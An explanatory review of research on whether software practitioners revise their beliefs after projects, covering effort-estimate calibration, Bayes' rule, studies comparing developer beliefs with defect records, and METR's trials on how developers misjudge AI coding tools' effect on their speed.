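# Why practitioners rarely revise beliefs after past projects: expert judgement, effort estimation and belief updating

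## What would it mean to learn from a past project?

Practitioners, the people who plan and carry out projects for a living, hold beliefs about their work, such as what causes defects, how long a job takes and how far to trust a forecast. Researchers who study expert judgement examine whether practitioners change those beliefs when the results come in. Much of the direct evidence concerns software development, where researchers can compare many small forecasts with time sheets. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have studied similar questions in other occupations. A recurring claim in the software literature is that practitioners rarely revise their beliefs after a project ends.

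In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen hired ten experienced consultants in Norway, at standard fees, to make the same five changes to a web-based system. (The work appeared in a journal in 2008 as *The Role of Outcome Feedback in Improving the Uncertainty Assessment*.) Before each task, the consultant estimated the hours it would take and then the probability that the actual hours would fall within 10% of that estimate. Developer A answered 70%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, but the actual hours fell outside that range all five times. Each time, he also gave a probability of at least 95% that the work would take between half and double his estimate, but two of the five tasks fell outside that range too.

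If his 70% and 80% confidence levels had been accurate and the tasks independent, five misses in a row would happen about once in 900 attempts. The tasks all concerned one system, so the misses may well have had a common cause, which would probably make five in a row less unlikely than that. He filled in the time sheet himself after every task, so he still had what psychologists call outcome feedback. He knew the result and the size of each miss, though not the reason for it, and nobody told him to use this information in the next forecast.

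### Three beliefs that a result can correct

A general claim, such as "distributed teams write worse code", covers many projects. Shrikanth and Menzies (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, took ten such claims from a survey of practitioners, including that files changed by more developers contain more bugs, which 64% endorsed. A single project provides little evidence for or against such a claim. A distributed team can write bad code for many other reasons, and nobody can observe what the same people would have written in one room.

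An effort estimate is much easier to check. In this field, it is a prediction of the work-hours a task will most likely take, so a developer who estimates 20 hours and spends 30 can see that the estimate was 10 hours too low. It remains unclear how much of that error will carry over to the next task, which will be different work.

Practitioners may also state how confident they are, as in "I am 80% sure." Only a run of results can refute this, because someone who is right to be 80% sure will still miss one time in five.

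A person can revise one of these beliefs without revising the others. Across the ten consultants, the average size of the estimation error fell from 74% of the actual effort on the first three tasks to 28% on the last two. Their average confidence in the narrow range of plus or minus 10% rose from 56% to 62%, while the share of results inside that range rose from 7% to 35%. Gruschke and Jørgensen attribute the better estimates mainly to growing familiarity with the system. They also allow for a more charitable reading of the confidence figures, in which the developers accepted that they had been overconfident earlier but thought they had improved enough to justify the same confidence now. Even on that reading, their confidence on the last two tasks was 27 percentage points too high.

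The opposite is just as possible. A developer might lower her confidence from 80% to 50% but keep estimating 20 hours for jobs that take 30. Either developer could finish the year without changing their opinion of distributed teams.

The distinction matters for budgets. Gruschke and Jørgensen give the example of a project leader who expects a cost of $100,000 and adds a buffer of $25,000. To judge whether the buffer is big enough, the leader needs to know the probability that the project will cost more than $125,000. A better estimate of the most likely cost does not provide that probability.

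### Measuring the miss

The table below describes one developer's work on five invented tasks. For each task, she gives an estimate and a prediction interval, which is a minimum and maximum with a stated probability that the result will fall between them. She sets this probability, called the confidence level, at 80% every time.

| Task | Estimate (hours) | Actual (hours) | Overrun | Relative error | 80% interval (hours) | Actual inside? |
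|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 25% | 20% | 16–26 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 50% | 8–14 | no |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 67% | 40% | 25–40 | no |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | −20% | −25% | 18–32 | yes |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 25% | 20% | 10–14 | no |

Overrun and relative error describe the same miss with different denominators:

overrun = (actual − estimate) ÷ estimate

relative error = (actual − estimate) ÷ actual

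Both are positive when the estimate was too low. Task 2 took twice as long as she expected, so the overrun is 100% and the relative error is 50%. Because relative error is divided by the actual time, it stays below 100% however badly someone underestimates, but it has no lower limit when they overestimate. For example, a job estimated at 20 hours and finished in 5 has a relative error of −300%. A reader comparing two studies therefore has to check which measure each one used.

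Her average relative error is 21% if the signs are kept and 31% if they are ignored. The signed average is lower because her estimate for Task 4 was too high, which partly cancels her other errors. The signed average measures bias, the tendency to err in one direction, while the unsigned average measures how far off she typically is. A developer's estimates can alternate between far too high and far too low, so that they show no bias but are still useless for planning. The fall from 74% to 28% among the Norwegian consultants is in unsigned figures.

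Confidence needs its own yardstick. The hit rate is the share of results that fell inside the intervals, here two out of five, or 40%. Overconfidence is the average confidence level minus the hit rate:

overconfidence = 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points

A negative number would mean that she was less sure than she had reason to be. But with only five tasks, a developer whose 80% intervals catch the result 80% of the time would still score two hits or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, so her record is little more than grounds for suspicion. Developer A's five misses are much harder to explain by chance.

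Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. A forecaster can have zero overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose she says 90% on half of her tasks and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time on each half. Her average confidence equals her hit rate, but she is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

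The developer in the table could become less overconfident in two ways. She could estimate better, so that more results fall inside her intervals, or she could lower her stated confidence from 80% to 40% and change nothing else. Widening her intervals while still saying 80% is much the same as lowering her confidence. Only lowering her confidence or widening her intervals requires her to revise what she believes about her own accuracy.

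### Bayes' rule

These measures show that a belief was off, but they do not say how much it ought to change. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence comes in equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence was if the hypothesis is true, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

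P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the belief before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the belief after it.

Take a manager who receives 80% intervals from a developer she has not worked with before. She thinks it 90% likely that the intervals are sound and will catch the result 80% of the time. She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that they catch it only 40% of the time. The first task comes in outside its interval. If the intervals are sound, a miss had a probability of 20%, and if they are poor, 60%. Overall, then, the probability of a miss was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her posterior is

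0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.24 = 0.75

and she should now be 75% sure, down from 90%, that the intervals are sound. If she stays at 89% she is guilty of under-revision, meaning that she has changed her belief less than the evidence warrants. If she drops to 30% and stops trusting the developer, that is over-revision. Her forecast for the next interval should move even less than her opinion of the developer, from a 76% chance of a hit to 70%. A small change after one project can therefore be exactly right.

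How much the manager should revise her belief depends on what she thinks caused the miss. If the client doubled the specification halfway through, a miss was about as likely with sound intervals as with poor ones, so she has no reason to revise it. This is a legitimate use of the rule, but it also gives people who don't want to change their minds a plausible excuse if nobody checks whether the specification really doubled. In more realistic cases, working out how far one project should move a belief takes more than a single step of arithmetic.

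### Where the claim comes from

The claim that practitioners rarely revise their beliefs can be traced through citations. In *Assessing Developer Beliefs*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2019) wrote that software engineering "seldom uses lessons from past projects" and that this harms new ones, citing a 2009 article by Jørgensen and Gruschke. They added that developers often assume that lessons from a few past projects hold for all future ones, citing a 2011 paper by Carol Passos and colleagues. They repeated both statements in their 2020 paper.

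An earlier version of the claim is both narrower and stronger. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) drew on the same two sources but wrote that experts rarely use past lessons to improve their reasoning "in effort estimation". A few lines later they complained of how quickly practitioners "form, freeze, and rarely revisit" their opinions in general. Later papers dropped the restriction to effort estimation. *Learning Actionable Analytics from Multiple Software Projects* (2017) says that the supposed "gurus" of software engineering rarely use past lessons. Gupta (2025) repeats the warning about gurus, with the same two citations, in *Implementing Effective Changes in Software Projects to Optimize Runtimes and Minimize Defects*.

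This repetition adds no evidence, and the two original sources support less than the later wording suggests. Jørgensen and Gruschke tested in an experiment whether lessons-learned sessions, structured reviews after each task, improve developers' estimates and their confidence in them. The experiment helps show whether one kind of review works, but it didn't measure how often practitioners use what they learned, which is what "seldom" and "rarely" describe.

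In a doctoral thesis on belief systems in software engineering, Passos (2017) reports three years of observation, interviews and document analysis in Brazilian software companies, and finds that past experience strongly influences how teams work. Fieldwork like this can show that people rely on experience, but it is poorly suited to showing how much a particular result changed a particular belief.

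The claim is both that practitioners make too little use of past projects and that they make too much of a few. Both can be true of the same person if she draws a sweeping conclusion from her first two or three projects and then doesn't revise it over the next twenty. In terms of Bayes' rule, she would be revising her beliefs too much early in her career and too little afterwards. But this is a guess about how beliefs change over time, and testing it would mean following the same people from one project to the next.

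### What would count as evidence

A proper test needs a record of the prior belief, made before anyone knows the project's result. Memory is not an adequate substitute because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been obvious once one knows it. Gruschke and Jørgensen kept their tasks short partly for this reason. Ordinary workplaces may keep no such record. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, found no consistent process even for gathering lessons from failures, and whether anyone applied a past lesson depended on individual memory or initiative. When asked about postmortems, one engineer there said the regular team meeting "maybe counts" as one.

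The test also needs a result measured in a way that is relevant to the belief. Hours are easy to measure, but to test a claim that distributed teams write worse code, someone has to define "worse code" and find similar teams for comparison.

A study of whether someone learned from a project also needs that same person's belief afterwards, and surveys fall short here. Shrikanth and Menzies compared opinions from 395 survey responses with the records of 46 open-source projects. Where the two disagree, the opinion may well be wrong for those projects, but nobody has shown that the people who hold it ever saw the contrary results, let alone that they saw them and kept their opinion anyway.

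Finally, we need a standard for how far the belief should have moved, since "she hardly changed her mind" is a criticism only if she ought to have changed it more. Developer A comes closer to meeting these conditions than most practitioners in the literature, with five stated probabilities and five results. He fails even the loose standard that confidence should drift towards one's own hit rate, because he started at 70%, missed every time, and ended at 70%. His record doesn't include his reasons, however. Each new probability concerned a new task, and he may have believed every time that he had now learned enough to get it right.

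## Where do developers' beliefs come from, and do project records support them?

Beliefs about what makes software good or bad are harder to check than effort estimates. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to compare such beliefs with records from the developers' own projects. Its survey went to about 2,500 developers, testers, program managers and their supervisors at Microsoft, and 564 replied. They rated 16 claims, most of them from published research, on a scale of 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists the four claims that divided respondents most, then the four that divided them least. A higher variance means the answers were more spread out.

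| Claim | Average rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The number of defects depends on the programming language | 3.17 | 1.16 |
| Fixing defects is riskier than adding features | 2.63 | 1.08 |
| Geographically distributed teams write code that is just as good | 2.86 | 1.07 |
| Experience of the project matters more than general programming experience | 3.50 | 1.06 |
| Asserts (lines that check an assumption while the program runs) improve quality | 3.78 | 0.89 |
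| Static analysis tools, which search code for errors without running it, improve quality | 3.77 | 0.87 |
| Coding standards improve quality | 4.18 | 0.79 |
| Code reviews improve quality | 4.48 | 0.64 |

Respondents' agreement with a claim was a poor guide to the strength of the research behind it. Code reviews, in which colleagues read and comment on new code, had the highest rating, and strong evidence for them goes back to work at IBM in the 1970s. Coding standards came second, but Devanbu and colleagues could find only one published study of their effect, which covered a single industrial case and found little sign of a benefit. Respondents also said that standards make code easier to read and maintain, which a count of defects would not measure. Earlier research gives fairly strong evidence that bug fixes are risky changes, yet respondents agreed with that claim less than with any other.

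### Experience, colleagues and stories

The researchers then asked each respondent what had shaped their opinions on the two claims they felt most strongly about. Respondents chose personal experience 1,033 times and nearly always ranked it first. They chose peers 674 times, mentors or managers 499 times and research papers 257 times. Articles in industry magazines ranked between mentors or managers and research papers. If all 564 respondents answered for two opinions each, they credited experience for about nine opinions in ten and research papers for fewer than one in four.

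Devanbu and colleagues object that one person's experience is a small sample and people remember upsetting events better than routine ones. They imagine a developer who once had a miserable time repairing someone else's bad bug fix and concludes that all bug fixes are risky. She may never have noticed the many fixes that caused no trouble. Her conclusion happens to be close to the research findings, but she could have reached it just as easily if it were false.

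The Brazilian fieldwork in Passos's thesis also pointed to experience, as had three earlier papers that Passos wrote with two colleagues. *The Role of Organizational Culture in Software Development Practices* (Passos, Mendonça and Cruzes, 2014) drew on interviews and observation in four companies. *Beliefs Underlying Teams Intention and Practice* (Passos, Cruzes and Mendonca, 2013) drew on interviews about the origins of teams' beliefs. The third paper, an ethnographic study (Passos, Cruzes and Mendonça, 2013), examined how agile teams, which work in short cycles and revise their plans as they go, manage themselves. Because the same three researchers wrote all three papers and used similar methods, the papers are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

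The Microsoft ranking also depends on people knowing where their opinions came from. For *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden about the stories, rules of thumb and rituals that circulate at work. Their examples of folklore include beliefs about where defects occur and the legend of the developer who is ten times as productive as others. A developer who hears from a colleague that distributed teams write bad code, and then remembers mainly the cases that fit, may sincerely credit her own experience for the belief. The study cannot show how often this happens, because it had only 12 interviewees, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Nobody appears to have repeated the Microsoft survey, so the ranking still rests on data from one company about a decade ago.

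### Do distributed teams write worse code?

Devanbu and colleagues then tested the claim that distributed teams write equally good code, partly because members of two large projects disagreed about it. Most respondents on Project A, an operating system, rejected the claim, while most on Project B, a web service, accepted it. Each project had around 8,000 developers in dozens of cities, so both groups had plenty of experience to draw on.

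Each project had at least 400,000 files, and the researchers counted the bug fixes for each file. They first predicted that count from the file's size, the number of changes to it, the number of developers who had changed it, and the share of changes made by the most active developer. Then they added whether more than 75% of the changes came from a single building, and measured how much the prediction improved. They repeated this for a single city, region and country.

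They expressed the improvement as Cohen's f²:

f² = (R² with location − R² without location) ÷ (1 − R² with location)

R² is the share of the variation between files that the prediction accounts for. By convention, an f² below 0.02 is too low to count even as a small effect. The highest of the eight results was 0.0035, for single buildings in Project B. The other four facts accounted for 34% of the variation there, and knowing the building raised this to about 34.2%.

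In both projects, files changed mostly by people in one building needed very slightly fewer fixes, but files changed mostly by people in one region or country needed slightly more. With so many files, even these tiny differences were statistically significant. The records of both projects therefore fit the opinion common on Project B rather than the one common on Project A.

The people on Project A may still have seen a real pattern. Devanbu and colleagues cite an earlier study of Windows Vista by Bird and others, in which components not developed mainly in one building had 15% more defects. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of developers who had worked on each component. The number of developers was a confounder, a factor linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome that can make the two look connected.

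Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a component with few developers has 10 defects and a component with many has 20, regardless of where the developers work. Suppose also that 20 of 100 components written in single buildings have many developers, compared with 38 of 100 distributed components. The single-building components then contain 1,200 defects and the distributed ones 1,380, which is 15% more, although distance had no effect. A developer on this project would correctly notice that distributed components have more defects, but she would probably blame distance instead of the number of developers.

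If spreading a project over several sites brings more developers to each file, correcting for the number of developers hides part of the effect of distribution. Cohen's f² also measures how much location improves a prediction, not the number of extra bugs. And the study counted only defects, whereas the respondents who disliked distributed work complained mostly about communication, including time zones and the lack of face-to-face contact. A team might overcome those problems by spending long evenings on the phone, without any effect on the bug count.

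It is also unclear how the people on Project A formed their opinion. Devanbu and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits existing beliefs or to interpret evidence as fitting them. Project A began near Microsoft's headquarters and stayed less spread out than Project B. At least three quarters of the changes came from one city in 90% of Project A's files and 80% of Project B's. Project A's developers may simply have trusted the arrangement they knew. But the researchers surveyed people once, at one company, and checked one claim out of 16. They did not ask whether anyone had seen the defect records or had ever changed their mind, so the study cannot show that anyone failed to revise a belief.

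### Seeing support in random data

An experiment can test for confirmation bias more directly because the researcher controls the evidence. Magne Jørgensen, who co-wrote the study of the ten Norwegian consultants, describes one in *Myths and Over-simplifications in Software Engineering*, submitted in 2012. He asked 50 developers at a company that had recently adopted agile methods whether they thought such methods worked. He classed 32 as believers and 18 as undecided, although the undecided included a few who expected agile methods to harm productivity or user satisfaction.

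Jørgensen then gave each developer one of ten data sets showing the productivity and user satisfaction of ten agile and ten traditional projects. He had generated all the figures at random, but told the developers that the data came from another company. He asked them to ignore their own experience and judge only from the data whether the company had benefited from agile methods. Among the believers, 60% saw a benefit and 22% saw the opposite. Among the undecided, 40% saw a benefit and 40% saw the opposite.

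The instruction to judge the data alone is important. Someone with good reasons to believe in agile methods should still believe in them after seeing neutral data. But if she reports that the data favour agile methods, she has used her belief as evidence for itself. Every new project could then strengthen the belief, almost regardless of how the project went.

However, this evidence is weak. If the believers had answered as the undecided did, about 13 of them would have seen a benefit instead of 19, so the result depends on about six people. Jørgensen writes that it is "highly unlikely" that belief and interpretation were independent, but he reports a p-value of 0.1, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The percentages for the believers also add up to 102. Devanbu and colleagues cite a later study by Jørgensen and Papatheocharous,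 in which managers' beliefs about types of contract affected how they interpreted random data. The same study found signs that prior beliefs may have influenced the results of published research, so research that tests developers' beliefs could be biased in the same way.

Jørgensen also traces several popular figures to their sources. For example, many people have repeated that software projects cost 189% more than planned on average. This number comes from a 1994 report by the Standish Group, an advisory firm. The tables in that report are consistent with an average overrun of about 89%, and the firm had asked IT executives for "failure stories". Other surveys put the average between 20% and 40%. Jørgensen suspects that the higher number spread because it helped sell advice and justify research on cost estimation.

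### Beliefs that hold for a while

A belief can be right about one release of a program and wrong about the next. Shrikanth and Menzies found many such cases when they compared ten claims about defects with open-source records. In the version of their study that covers 37 projects, they calculated the correlation between a warning sign in each file, such as the number of people who had changed it before a release, and the number of bugs that developers fixed in the file over the next six months. They counted a correlation of 0.4 as minimal support and 0.6 as strong support, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

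Project records strongly supported two claims. Files that had been part of large changes tended to have more bugs later (median correlation 0.71), and so did files with a high proportion of minor contributors (0.63). Only 30% of the practitioners surveyed had endorsed the claim about minor contributors. The most popular claim, which 76% endorsed, was that files with a complex history of changes tend to be buggy, and its median correlation was 0.46.

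The other eight claims had weaker support, with medians between 0.43 and 0.51, which still counts as minimal support or better on the researchers' scale. But the support was inconsistent across releases. Only 24% of the projects supported all ten claims, and in those projects the support appeared in 10% to 36% of releases. The association with minor contributors weakened over time in 51% of the projects and strengthened in 2%.

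These medians probably overstate the support for the beliefs, because Shrikanth and Menzies left out every correlation that was not statistically significant at the 1% level. The same filter casts doubt on their finding that support is stronger in small releases. A release with 17 changed files needs a correlation of roughly 0.6 to pass the filter, so the small releases that remained were bound to show strong support.

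Even so, the instability may explain why developers hold mistaken beliefs. Shrikanth and Menzies argue that developers believe things that were relevant to their earlier work but may no longer be relevant to their current work. If so, the mistaken beliefs were sound when developers formed them.

### Can old data refute a belief about present work?

In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) tested five beliefs, some dating from the 1960s, that they took from a 2003 textbook. They used the records of 1,356 developers who took a training course between 1995 and 2006. Each developer wrote ten small programs and logged their time and defects.

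| Belief | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and defects depend on a program's length, whatever the language | One task in C and in C#, with programs of similar length | C# developers worked faster and had fewer defects |
| Object-oriented languages reduce errors | Defects in five languages | Fewer defects in C# and Visual Basic than in C, but not in Java or C++ |
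| Quality brings productivity | Defects from design and coding, and defects in testing | Median correlation of 0.6 |
| Developers' performance varies considerably | Coding speed and defects | No correlation |
| It takes 5,000 hours to turn a novice into an expert | Developers with more and with less than three years' experience | No overall difference in speed or defects |

Shrikanth and colleagues conclude that the data support only the belief that quality brings productivity, but some of their tests do not fit the beliefs very well. The absence of a correlation between speed and defects does not show how widely developers differ, since one could be ten times as fast as another while both made the same number of mistakes. The test of quality and productivity is also indirect, because it did not measure speed. It shows that people who make more mistakes early on have more left to fix in testing,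 which is a good reason to expect slower work.

The belief that developers vary is an academic version of the legend that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. Jørgensen thinks the tenfold ratio may come from a 1968 study, which had only 12 participants according to Shrikanth and colleagues. He points out that the gap between the best and worst programmer tends to grow with the number of people compared and the difficulty of the task, so no single ratio could be right.

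Shrikanth and colleagues write that none of the five beliefs has strong support "presently", although their latest data are from 2006. They accept that the beliefs may once have been true. Old data can still refute a belief that something is true everywhere and always. For example, if the choice of programming language made a clear difference in 2003, it is false that language never matters.

This result is weaker evidence about present work. The programs in the course were typically 100 to 200 lines long and mostly statistical, and a developer could usually finish one in an afternoon. The instructors told people not to use library procedures and to turn off the live error checking in their editors. Experience may matter most for what this setting left out, such as knowing the libraries or finding one's way around a large system. None of the data involve AI coding tools. A manager who has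 watched senior staff make fewer mistakes on her company's payment system therefore has little reason to change her mind because of this result. The researchers also did not ask whether any of the 1,356 developers held the five beliefs.

### The case for local experience

Practitioners can reasonably defend trusting their own experience over published research. *Persuading Developers to 'Buy into' Software Process Improvement* (Rainer, Hall and Baddoo, 2003) describes an apparent contradiction. Developers in a focus group said they would accept new ways of working if they had "evidence of benefits", but other publications described developers who set evidence aside in favour of a respected colleague's opinion. The paper suggests that practitioners trust local opinion most, then local data, then opinion from elsewhere, and finally data from elsewhere. This order is a conjecture based on eight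 lines from one focus group and on four published papers, although the project had held 43 such discussions at 13 companies.

They also give reasons why the preference may be sensible. Companies have to adjust estimation models to their own circumstances, which suggests that a finding from one organisation may not hold in another. A local expert knows the system, has shown her competence to her colleagues over time, and can answer a question far faster than anyone could run a study. Microsoft respondents mostly agreed that the factors behind defects vary from project to project (an average of 3.80), and the open-source records support this view.

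There is also a statistical argument for being slow to accept a surprising result. Devanbu and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the risk that a positive finding is false:

risk = (1 − π) × α ÷ [π × (1 − β) + (1 − π) × α]

Here π is the prior probability that the claim is true, α is the chance that a study finds an effect that does not exist, and β is the chance that it misses a real one. In their example, the claim has a 25% chance of being true, α is 5% and β is close to zero. The risk is then 0.0375 ÷ 0.2875, or 13%. If a developer's experience makes the claim look only 5% likely, and that experience is a fair guide, the risk rises to 49%. Real studies also miss some effects, which raises the risk further.

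This argument works best against small experiments with human participants, as Devanbu and colleagues acknowledge. In a study of hundreds of thousands of files, chance is a minor worry compared with confounders.

The argument that every project is different is a weaker defence for the people on Project A, because the evidence against their belief came from their own project. Years of work on an operating system do not give anyone a count of its bug fixes by location, let alone one that allows for the number of developers. The argument therefore mainly supports relying on a project's own records rather than on experience of working on it. Similarly, Shrikanth and Menzies recommend that project leaders keep checking which effects appear in the current project and stop acting on those that have disappeared.

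## Do developers notice how AI tools change their speed?

Researchers can check a developer's belief that a tool saves her time by measuring her work with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for AI coding tools in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recorded what developers believed before and after the work, as well as what actually happened, a combination that is rare in research on practitioners' beliefs.

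Sixteen developers took part between February and June 2025. On average they had worked on their open-source projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could choose any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

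The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, issues took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for that slowdown. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although the researchers paid them more for accurate forecasts. On average, 34 economics experts predicted a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

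The 24% figure combines separate forecasts for every issue, while the 20% figure comes from a single question in an exit survey, so the drop may not mean that developers revised their beliefs slightly in the right direction. Both figures are also averages, so some developers may have revised their beliefs a lot while others became more optimistic. The researchers estimate that AI slowed down 75% of the developers, so a few of those who believed in a speedup may have been right about themselves.

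### The missing comparison

Developers don't do the same issue twice, so one who finishes an issue in 119 minutes with AI cannot see that it would have taken her 100 minutes without it. Developer A, the Norwegian consultant who missed his own range five times, knew about every miss, but the developers in METR's trial received no such feedback about the effect of AI. They could see when an issue took longer than they had forecast, but the issue may have been harder than it looked.

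In principle they could have compared their average times with and without AI, since they kept records and the coin flip made the two groups of issues comparable. But each developer completed only about 15 issues. Suppose that one of them does eight with AI and seven without, and that her issues take 110 minutes on average without AI, with a standard deviation of 70 minutes. (The developers' forecasts varied by about that much.) If AI adds 19%, it costs her 21 minutes per issue. The standard error of the difference between her two averages is

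70 × √(1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 36 minutes

With that much noise, there is more than a one-in-four chance that her own records would wrongly show AI making her faster. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the slowdown at the usual 5% significance level, she would need roughly 170 issues in each group. At two hours per issue, that is nearly 700 hours of work, and the tools might well have changed before she finished. The researchers needed fewer issues because they pooled results from all 16 developers and used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

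The same developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take long, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 for issues where AI was allowed and 0.59 for the others. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the issues where they predicted the largest speedups, of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted speedup shrank. They could make both kinds of prediction without knowing the average effect of AI. For example, if a developer forecasts every AI-assisted issue at two thirds of its actual length, her forecasts will correlate perfectly with the actual times, but she will still be wrong about how much time AI saves her.

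A plausible explanation is that developers have had years of finding out how long each issue took, but they never find out how AI changed that time. The trial does not test this. Doing so would require showing some of the developers their measured results and seeing whether they changed their minds.

The developers were free to stop using AI, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had noticed it. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism about AI among the likely causes of the slowdown.

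### How far to trust the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The interval widens somewhat if it also allows for chance in which developers took part. However, the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI made issues take only 2% longer, a belief that it cut the time by 20% would still be 22 percentage points too optimistic.

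The developers also knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of issues they had handled before, and several developers said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. Fewer than half had used Cursor before the trial, though they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These are good reasons not to expect the same slowdown, or perhaps the same misjudgement, elsewhere.

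In an earlier trial, programmers underestimated how much AI sped them up. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that they estimated their gain at only about 35%. The groups in the two trials gave fairly similar estimates, 20% and 35%, although AI had slowed one group down and made the other much faster. With only two studies, this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if people report a general impression that AI helps.

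The developers in METR's trial may have been reporting how pleasant or easy the work felt rather than how long it took. The survey question was explicitly about time, with 2 meaning that AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 that it had made them twice as slow. But the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after the last issue, and by then they may have mostly remembered an impression of ease. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably found some benefit in it.

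Larger surveys suggest that people do distinguish between saving time and liking a tool. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), reported hours saved were almost unrelated to whether AI made work more or less mentally demanding (a correlation of 0.11). If answers about time only reflected enjoyment or ease, both correlations should be much higher. However, these correlations only compare people's opinions with each other, so they don't show whether the reported time savings are accurate.

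Developers may also leave out waiting time when they estimate how long work took, perhaps because waiting does not feel like work. Screen recordings from METR's trial show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. This explanation is only a guess, and it cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the recordings.

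### Developers who would not work without AI

The slowdown was measured with models that have long since been replaced, so it isn't evidence about current tools. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its approach. The table compares the second experiment's estimates with those from the first. A negative change means developers were faster with AI.

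| Developers | Number | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, though neither interval excludes zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

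One participant admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment is therefore missing many of the tasks on which developers thought AI helped most. They may well have been right about those tasks, and METR believes AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026. But the belief became harder to test as developers grew more convinced of it. A developer outside an experiment can face the same problem, because once she uses AI for everything, she has no recent work done without it for comparison.

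### What later comparisons add

By 2026, developers were reporting much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. But the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour and count the days it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though she would never have built it without AI. To estimate how much time she saved, she has to judge which tasks she would have done without AI and how long they would have taken.

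METR doubted the largest estimates. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and METR is confident that the two whose published work it could see overstated the gain in value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, hearing about other people's measured results can change a belief that personal experience does not change. But METR also says its staff may have overcorrected, or may do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were hardly a random sample.

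Reviews of the research find a similar gap between reported and measured gains. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that studies of perceived productivity are more positive than studies with objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reports and the lowest measured effects. It also compares METR's trial with a study that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, made of its own staff. Because both involved AI models from 2025, it attributes the difference in their results to "measurement method alone". That goes too far, because the people and tasks also differed, and Anthropic found a 67% rise in code changes merged per engineer per day as well as a self-reported gain of 50%.

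Measuring the same people's beliefs and results would give better evidence. METR knew of only one field experiment that had done this, its own 2025 trial. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with two years of activity logs from 800 developers and a survey of 62. In the logs, AI users wrote more code, deleted more and switched between activities more often. The survey respondents reported higher productivity but little other change. However, they were a separate sample, and the logs do not show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

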